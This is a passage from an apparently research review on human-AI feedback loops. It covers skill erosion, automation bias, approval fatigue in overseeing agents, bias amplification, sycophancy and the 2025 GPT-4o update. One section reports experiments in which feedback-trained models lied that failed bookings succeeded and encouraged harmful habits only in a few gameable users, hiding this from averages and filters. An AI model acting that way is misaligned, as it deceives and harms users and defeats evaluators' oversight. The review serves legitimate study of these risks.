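Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about causes, though over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and about half, chosen at random, had a sidebar chatbot that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and compared the groups on three more problems.

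| Task | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The top row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. When the improved design screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. With that design, the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

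The experiments show the harm from missed practice more clearly than the loss of an existing skill. By the time of the fraction tests, the control group had just worked through eleven or twelve problems alone and had seen the right solution after each mistake. The skipping is harder to interpret because some of it may have been due to annoyance. People had just lost a tool that did the work for them, and their pay did not depend on their answers. In the two later experiments the control group also lost a sidebar, but it held only general tips or worked examples they had already seen. The tests came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even an hour.

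Liu and colleagues propose a feedback loop as the explanation. After a chatbot has solved problems in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, so people are more likely to ask the chatbot next time. If this effect is strong enough, it could produce the downward spiral, but the experiments could not test this because participants never regained access to the chatbot after losing it.

How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. In the improved fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two kinds of user had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison does not prove that hints protect learning.

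### Less checking

A person can keep a skill but fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The clearest estimate of this bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection. The researchers simulated the product and chose its errors, so these figures cannot be applied directly to hospitals.

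In the mammogram experiment, the system's error rate was fixed once the errors began. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system gets steadily worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They describe all the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its suggestions were right for 90% of the first block of ten recordings, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last. As a further clue, the picture shown with each sound in the last block came from a different recording.

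The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where chance would give 50%. Half of them had to record their own judgement before seeing the system's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to make people think before a machine's answer can influence them. Those first judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so these participants had not lost their skill. Instead, they gave up correct answers after seeing the system's wrong ones. In the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap may be partly luck, but judging first showed no sign of helping.

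### Trust that lags behind accuracy

The participants' average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale as it went from nearly always right to always wrong. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner, and by about as much. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

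A rough calculation shows how often participants who judged first would have disagreed with the system. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the system is right about the same recording. The two would disagree on about 2.6 of ten recordings when the system is 90% accurate, 4.4 at 60%, 5 at 50% and 8 at 0%. With so few recordings, the early decline in accuracy is easy to miss. Eight disagreements in ten should be easy to notice, but participants were not told which answers were right, so they could attribute each disagreement to their own error. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, within one sitting, and the last block combined two faults. On a ward, a decline could be slower and subtler, and so harder to notice, though doctors there have other information about the patient.

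Seeing the results does not always correct misplaced trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well for everybody in one experiment and did not work at all in the other. Although the physicians could see who recovered, in both experiments they gave the treatment more often to the patients the system had flagged and judged it more effective for them.

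Physicians' own treatment choices may mislead them about the accuracy of an AI system. A physician who treats nearly all the patients the system flags sees many recoveries after treatment and hardly any without it, even if every one of those patients would have recovered anyway. The system's label thus influences the evidence the physician uses to judge it. As a result, experience alone may take a long time to correct doctors' trust in the system.

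### The augmentation trap

People can lose skill by relying on AI even when no one makes a mistake. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model how much a worker should use AI when it raises output now but erodes skill over time. In their model, a rational decision-maker may choose a level of use that lowers the worker's productivity in the long run. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model to whole organisations, defines the trap as an outcome in which the worker's lifetime welfare is lower than it would have been without AI. This can happen when the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores the skill's value to the worker, for example in a later job.

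Whether AI raises a worker's total output can depend on the time horizon. In an invented example, a worker produces 100 units a year unaided. With AI the worker produces 120 in the first year, but skill erodes and output falls by 5 a year until it levels off at 80. A manager who will leave after five years adopts the AI because it yields 550 units over that period instead of 500. Over a 20-year career, however, the worker produces 1,780 units instead of 2,000. A later manager cannot easily reverse the decision. By then the worker may produce only 60 units a year without AI, so giving it up would lower output for the next few years.

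Even someone who considers their whole career may adopt the AI if they discount future output heavily enough, and in this example 20% a year is enough. *The Capability Transfer* adds that AI raises output at first whether or not a trap follows, so a firm cannot tell from its early productivity figures whether one will. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds in a related model that the gain from more AI assistance can disappear, either because workers lose skill or because they put in less effort.

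A better AI system can make skill harder to keep. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a worker who is less skilled than the system. Its equations use four quantities:

- h, from 0 to 1, is how far the firm keeps the worker engaged in the task.
- π is how often the system fails.
- γ is how fast skill erodes.
- φ is how fast the worker learns.

Skill erodes in proportion to γ(1 − h)(1 − π), when the firm leaves the task to a system that is working. It grows in proportion to φhπ(1 − π), because the worker learns both from the system's good output and from stepping in when it fails. Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which gives

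h = γ / (γ + φπ).

If learning is ten times as fast as erosion, the firm needs an engagement level of 17% when the system fails half the time, 50% when it fails one time in ten, and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony that the more reliable the system is, the more of its labour savings a firm must give up to keep a competent substitute. This result assumes that practice comes from real failures. Simulated failures would let workers practise without making the system less reliable.

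### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, so checking their work becomes a large part of the user's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this checking erodes the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). In their account, users must pursue their own goal while also approving actions, foreseeing their consequences, and following plans and tool calls that arrive faster than anyone can read. Most requests for approval are routine, so people stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge that would help them spot mistakes.

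Mitchell and colleagues then describe how users' fatigue can affect training. Developers often use people's approval to judge and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those make careful review even less likely, so the next round of approvals is an even worse guide. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers count approval as success, when the real aim is a correct action that someone has examined.

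This position paper presents the complete loop as a possibility. Evidence that doesn't involve AI agents supports several of the links, but for approval fatigue with agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on developers' reports about their own work. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by classifying risk scenarios for workplace agents. In 1,420 of them (17%), workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. These figures count scenarios, so they don't measure how often real workers stop checking.

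Logs that followed the same users for months would be better evidence, but they could still be misread. A user who approves more and interrupts less may be tired, or may have learned correctly that the agent is good at the task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing review time with the complexity of the work. A user who spends no longer reviewing a complicated plan than a simple one has probably stopped reading the plans.

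They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs permission, often several steps into a plan. That shows the task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. They reply, more convincingly, that developers align systems partly by training them on human ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output. If raters have stopped checking, the system would be trained on their mistakes.

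### Keeping skill and attention

Mitchell and colleagues draw up a long inventory of remedies, most of them from earlier research on automation:

- Developers can make users think at important moments, by asking for their own decision first, asking what evidence would change their mind, or requiring an explicit check before a risky step.
- Developers can ask for approval less often, by setting limits within which the agent acts freely, grouping related actions into one review, and leaving software to verify whatever needs no judgement.
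- Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Employers can choose reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from approving, and drop targets that reward speed.
- Both can monitor the quality of review, for instance with planted errors, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also surveillance of workers.

The inventory is a proposal, and the heart-sound experiment, published three months later, is evidence against one item in it. Asking people for their own decision first did not stop them from dropping correct answers. Earlier experiments had found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, so the technique may work for some tasks or kinds of error but not others. Schlicker and colleagues add that it could still preserve skill because it makes people practise on every case, though this takes extra time.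 It may therefore help with lost practice while doing little to correct misplaced trust. To address trust, they suggest displaying the system's uncertainty and having hospitals and developers do monitoring, since they can see patterns across many patients that one doctor cannot.

Several proposals aim to keep people in practice. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems which divide tasks between people and agents should sometimes give people work that an agent could do more efficiently, to maintain their skills. For junior staff, agents would supply templates and partial solutions and withdraw them as the person improves. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* lists remedies based on Caosun and Aral's paper,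 including more support for novices, more critical review for experts, and judging performance over longer periods. Of these, longer evaluation addresses the cause of the trap most directly, because it changes managers' incentives.

Some evidence suggests that a tool's design affects how well its users learn and keep skills. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the problems reduced the harm but did not remove it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly reports that, in studies of programmers and students, those who delegated whole tasks to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with it preserved learning.

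Training with AI might build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, too few to tell whether the training or differences between the doctors explained the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas while they use it. The trials do not show how well trainees perform later without it, which is the review's priority question for future research. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided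 detection held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

### When a lost skill no longer matters

People have given up many skills to machines without regret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, contrary to fears at the time. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change in colonoscopy as "skill reallocation". If a program reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. They consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

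That condition is hard to meet. The tool has to be available whenever someone needs it, unless the work can wait. Either software or a person without the old skill has to be able to notice when the tool is wrong. And no other necessary skill can depend on the lost one, which is why Liu and colleagues worry about fractions, which students need to learn algebra. A calculator easily meets the condition when the user is an adult who already understands arithmetic. It also gives the same answer no matter who uses it or how the world changes, so trust in it stays justified.

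Losing skill is harder to accept with the AI systems in these studies. The Polish centres deliberately switched their program off on some days, so the doctors needed their unaided skill every week. The hypothetical intensive-care program's errors are hard to detect because a patient who dies after a false alarm looks like a correct prediction. Only a doctor who can still judge the patient independently could tell the difference. With an AI agent, whether losing skill matters depends on what protects the user from the agent's mistakes. Users don't need to remember how to produce a result that software can verify, but if their own review is the safeguard, losing skill weakens it.

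## How do people and AI systems change each other's judgements?

In the heart-sound experiment, doctors formed good first judgements and then dropped them when the AI system disagreed. An AI system can also change a person's first judgement, before they have seen the system's answer. If developers then train the next system on those judgements, people and AI can make each other's judgements even less accurate.

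### A small bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the fullest laboratory test of this loop, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They gave that answer most often in the first block of trials, at 57%, and the bias shrank with practice.

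The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when they trained it on the correct answers, so the bias came from the human labels. The bias grew because those labels were noisy as well as biased, with only 63% correct. When a network cannot predict individual labels well, it can gain accuracy by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation with random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and the network learned to answer "more sad" every time. When they put the same 3-point bias into otherwise accurate labels, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

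In the third stage, 50 new people judged arrays alone and showed no overall bias (49.9% of their answers were "more sad"). They then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same array, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

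For comparison, the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the network. This middle group saw the original participants' answers and then judged new arrays, with a bias about as large as the original. The final group saw the middle group's answers and did not become more biased. Two more groups received false information about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own first answers "more sad", first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
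|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant change | 11% |

Whether people changed an answer depended mostly on whether they believed it came from an AI. The bias they learned over time depended on both this belief and the answers themselves. Even ordinary human answers made people more biased when labelled as coming from an AI.

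The original bias was 3 percentage points. The final group's bias was 6 points on average and 11 in the last block, so one trip around the loop multiplied the bias by between two and four. If this continued, the loop gain would be well above 1. But the experiment covers only one trip, because nobody trained a second network on the final group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the learned bias lasts after people stop interacting with the AI. It might fade, since the original bias faded within 100 trials.

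An accurate AI improved people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own first estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15.0. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by only 2 points. In follow-up studies with a single algorithm over five blocks, both effects were larger and grew with time. People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

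Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures it made of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. The percentage barely changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

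### Signs of the loop in chatbot use

People now discuss political and moral questions with chatbots, and forming opinions on these is more complicated than judging faces. Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives a threshold above which a group locks in a false belief, looked for a similar process in these opinions, first in a simulation and then in real chat logs.

In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy playing an expert read all the opinions and sent out a summary. The others then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the expert. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme of the range.

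That result is weak evidence about people. The same model played every agent, so its biases may have influenced the view the group ended up with. The agents also received no new evidence about the topic, whereas the theorem assumes that everyone takes a new measurement at each step. A group that hears only one trusted source will probably converge on that source's view whether or not the source learns from the group.

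The chat logs come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they drew random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. Diversity is close to 1 if most pairs share only a very large branch, which means users are writing about unrelated things, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

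Over the year, diversity on those value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Diversity across all concepts fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise as users discover how many things a chatbot can do. They also considered whether users had moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain such a large difference in value-laden topics.

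In their second test, the researchers looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If everything else that affects diversity changes smoothly, a sudden bend in the trend on that date suggests that the switch caused it. The trend in the main measure bent downward at all three switches for which they had data. For the last switch of GPT-3.5 Turbo, several other measures showed no clear effect, and one pointed upward. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not.

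Release dates are weak evidence for a feedback loop, even if the bends are real. Besides containing newer human data, a new version may, for example, be better at some tasks or write longer answers, and either could change what people type next. Unrelated events may also have happened around the same time, and three dates are too few to average out such coincidences. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. They propose a randomised test that outsiders could run, in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for some users. Less diverse conversation is also a much weaker outcome than a false belief that nobody can correct.

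### How sycophancy sustains itself

Sycophancy is a more specific form of the loop, and researchers have better evidence for its individual steps. Users reward agreement, developers train on those rewards, and the next version of the chatbot agrees with users more. Meanwhile, users become more confident in what they already believed, which may make a chatbot that disagrees seem even less helpful.

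*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the first and last links. The study first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, the models did so 49% more often than people, according to a commentary, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). The preprint also reports that the models cleared the user of blame in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had voted that the user was in the wrong. A model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of them, so the comparison with human advice is better evidence that the models favour the user.

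Eight hundred people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot, over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot, the sycophantic one, endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less often. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

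The study compared two chatbots, so some of the gap may have arisen because the second version persuaded people to take the other side. It also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether they later apologised. Even so, the ratings alone are a problem for developers, because people preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

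### Certainty without progress

Sycophantic AI could mislead even a perfectly rational user, not only a vain one. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe someone who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it. If the person assumes the examples are a random sample of reality, they will treat each one as new evidence for the hypothesis.

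Suppose a hidden rule allows 100 number sequences, and a user thinks this rule and a narrower one, which allows only 10 of them, are equally likely. A sequence that fits the narrow rule has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if that rule is right and a 1 in 100 chance if the wide rule is right. Each such sequence the chatbot shows multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by ten, so after two, the user is 99% sure of the wrong rule. If the chatbot had drawn sequences at random from those the true rule allows, each one would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

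Batista and Griffiths proved that, across many such users, average belief in each hypothesis stays exactly the same. In the example, half the users state the narrow rule and become surer of it, while the other half state the wide rule and mostly become surer of that. These changes cancel out, so the chatbot makes users more certain without bringing them closer to the truth on average.

In an experiment testing this, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "all even numbers", but many people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1, whose instructions were varied.

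| Instructions to the model | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give even-number sequences from a random list | 29.5% |
| Give sequences that contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Give sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

The unmodified model did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence about as much. More people dropped out when the sequences were random, but even if every dropout had failed, that group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

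These results probably have less to do with flattery than the word "sycophancy" suggests. People who received explicit praise found the rule at least as often as those who used the unmodified model. The model's choice of examples seems to have been what mattered. A chatbot could therefore mislead users without complimenting them, by supplying only evidence that fits what they have said. The task took only about five minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

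### When the user is vulnerable

Most people who discuss a suspicion with a chatbot also have friends who will question it, but *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on users who don't. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. In the paper's version, a user mentions a paranoid belief, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user states it more firmly. That statement stays in the conversation and shapes the chatbot's later replies.

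Several features of mental illness could strengthen this feedback loop. People with psychosis tend to reach confident beliefs on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then see fewer people who might disagree with them. Isolation also leads to longer and more frequent chatbot use. In British clinics, two members of the group have seen patients with emerging psychosis and mania whose cases seemed to follow this pattern.

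As a first test, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because no real people took part, the simulation shows how readily the model adapts to a paranoid speaker but provides little evidence about whether patients would respond in the same way. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their account as speculative and say that nobody knows how common such cases are.

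Longer studies of real users are hard to interpret for a different reason. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but let participants decide how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

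In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for the sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment was early, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of the changes.

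Before launch, the model went through four kinds of check:

- Standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

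OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the sycophantic model, so a trial that measures what users like will tend to favour a sycophantic update, which is much the same weakness that the new reward signal had.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The fault was obvious enough for users and staff to notice within a weekend. A model that became slightly more agreeable with each of many updates would be much harder to catch, because testers would compare each version with one that was nearly as agreeable.

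OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, to invite some users to try certain models early, and to announce even subtle changes. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since users may be satisfied because a chatbot has changed their views.

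### Training directly on user feedback

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings become the main target of training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the ones that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

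Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. In one setting, it tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to support harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

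At first, all the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only 2% of them "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is the best strategy for a system trained to please both groups, and it hides the harm from anyone who looks only at averages. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of the affected users on average, and there is about a 13% chance that it would include none.

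Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, but neither fully solved the problem. They first mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the data. The harmful behaviour remained, but the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it would have looked safer. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

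Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot has learned to pick out its most suggestible users. The users in these experiments were simulated, and real users' ratings are messier, which could slow this kind of learning. The simulated users' descriptions also made the gameable ones fairly easy to identify, although Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on telling the model that a user was gullible. They found similar harmful behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

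The GPT-4o update added user ratings to other training signals, which resulted in widespread flattery, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out particular users. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give false information and confirm users' mistaken beliefs. Training a model towards qualities that users like can therefore make it more sycophantic, even without thumbs-up ratings.

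### Which preferences should count?

Developers use ratings to learn what people prefer. But if a chatbot changes what people want, a high rating may come from someone it has already persuaded. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI system should serve in that case.

In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. She later asks it to order fast food. The assistant could honour either request. If developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content. She would approve of this result, even though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

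Carroll and colleagues extend a standard mathematical model of decision-making to study such cases. The standard model scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in their version the score also depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which the AI system's actions can change. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

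In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now never wants to see them, and scores the first one at −100. Once he believes in them, he scores each further one at +100. After two steps the total is zero, and after three it is +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

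Planning less far ahead does not reliably prevent such influence. It would protect Bob, but a system that optimizes only for the next click is rewarded for offering clickbait, which attracts attention at first but reduces trust later. A longer planning horizon would include that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
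|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that course |
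| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic | The person's at the next moment only | Still rewards quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set that the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

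Standard training on human ratings most resembles the final objective, which scores a system by the preferences people end up with, because people judge an answer after reading it. Flattery can therefore improve a rating by changing the rater's mood or opinion. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can also fail, in two ways. First, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences, the system will work to keep him believing them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say that he wants to stay as he is. Second, if a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, an assistant scored by his initial preferences will push him into it and keep him there.

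The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. An AI system may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about rates the outcome at least as highly as having no help from the system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. A tutor could pass if students value what the course teaches both before and after taking it. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, because his present self objects to any conversion.

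The test rules out an action if the person would object to it in any state of mind the system could produce, including those that only manipulation would produce. A more persuasive system can produce more such states, so fewer of its possible actions pass. A very persuasive tutor might have to stay silent because it could, in principle, turn a student into someone who hated learning. Excluding states that only manipulation would produce would solve this problem, but somebody would first have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, and the test was meant to avoid that decision.

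We cannot make that decision from the mathematics either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe quite different situations. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with something that Bob resists at first and is rightly glad of later, the influence would look welcome, but the equations would be the same. Still, people often help friends whose wishes are changing, in ways that most of us find acceptable and without any general theory, and Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might be able to do the same. Where no helpful action would satisfy every version of a person, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

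## What happens when the environment changes as well?

In most of the experiments so far, the task stayed the same while people and AI systems changed each other. In ordinary use, the environment also changes, as when roads close, diseases spread or companies redesign their products. These changes can turn a helpful feedback loop into a harmful one, and the loop can hide the changes from the people who ought to respond.

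### How roadworks can tip the balance

Navigation apps can do harm when many people use them. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a study in which Cornacchia and colleagues used a traffic simulator to estimate how real-time navigation affects a city. In the simulation, navigation could increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using it passed a threshold.

An invented example shows where such a threshold can come from. A thousand drivers commute on a highway that always takes 30 minutes. An app recommends a side road to all its users. That road takes 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 drivers on it. Later, roadworks narrow the side road, and it takes an extra minute for every 10 drivers rather than every 20.

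| Share of drivers using the app | Total minutes saved, normal road | Total minutes saved, during roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20% | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 30% | 0 | −4,500 |
| 40% | −2,000 | −10,000 |

The threshold is 30% on the normal road and 15% during the roadworks. If 20% of drivers use the app, it saves 1,000 minutes on the normal road but wastes 1,000 during the roadworks, although neither the app nor its users have changed. Real apps measure traffic and would send some drivers back to the highway, so the true threshold depends partly on how fast the apps react.

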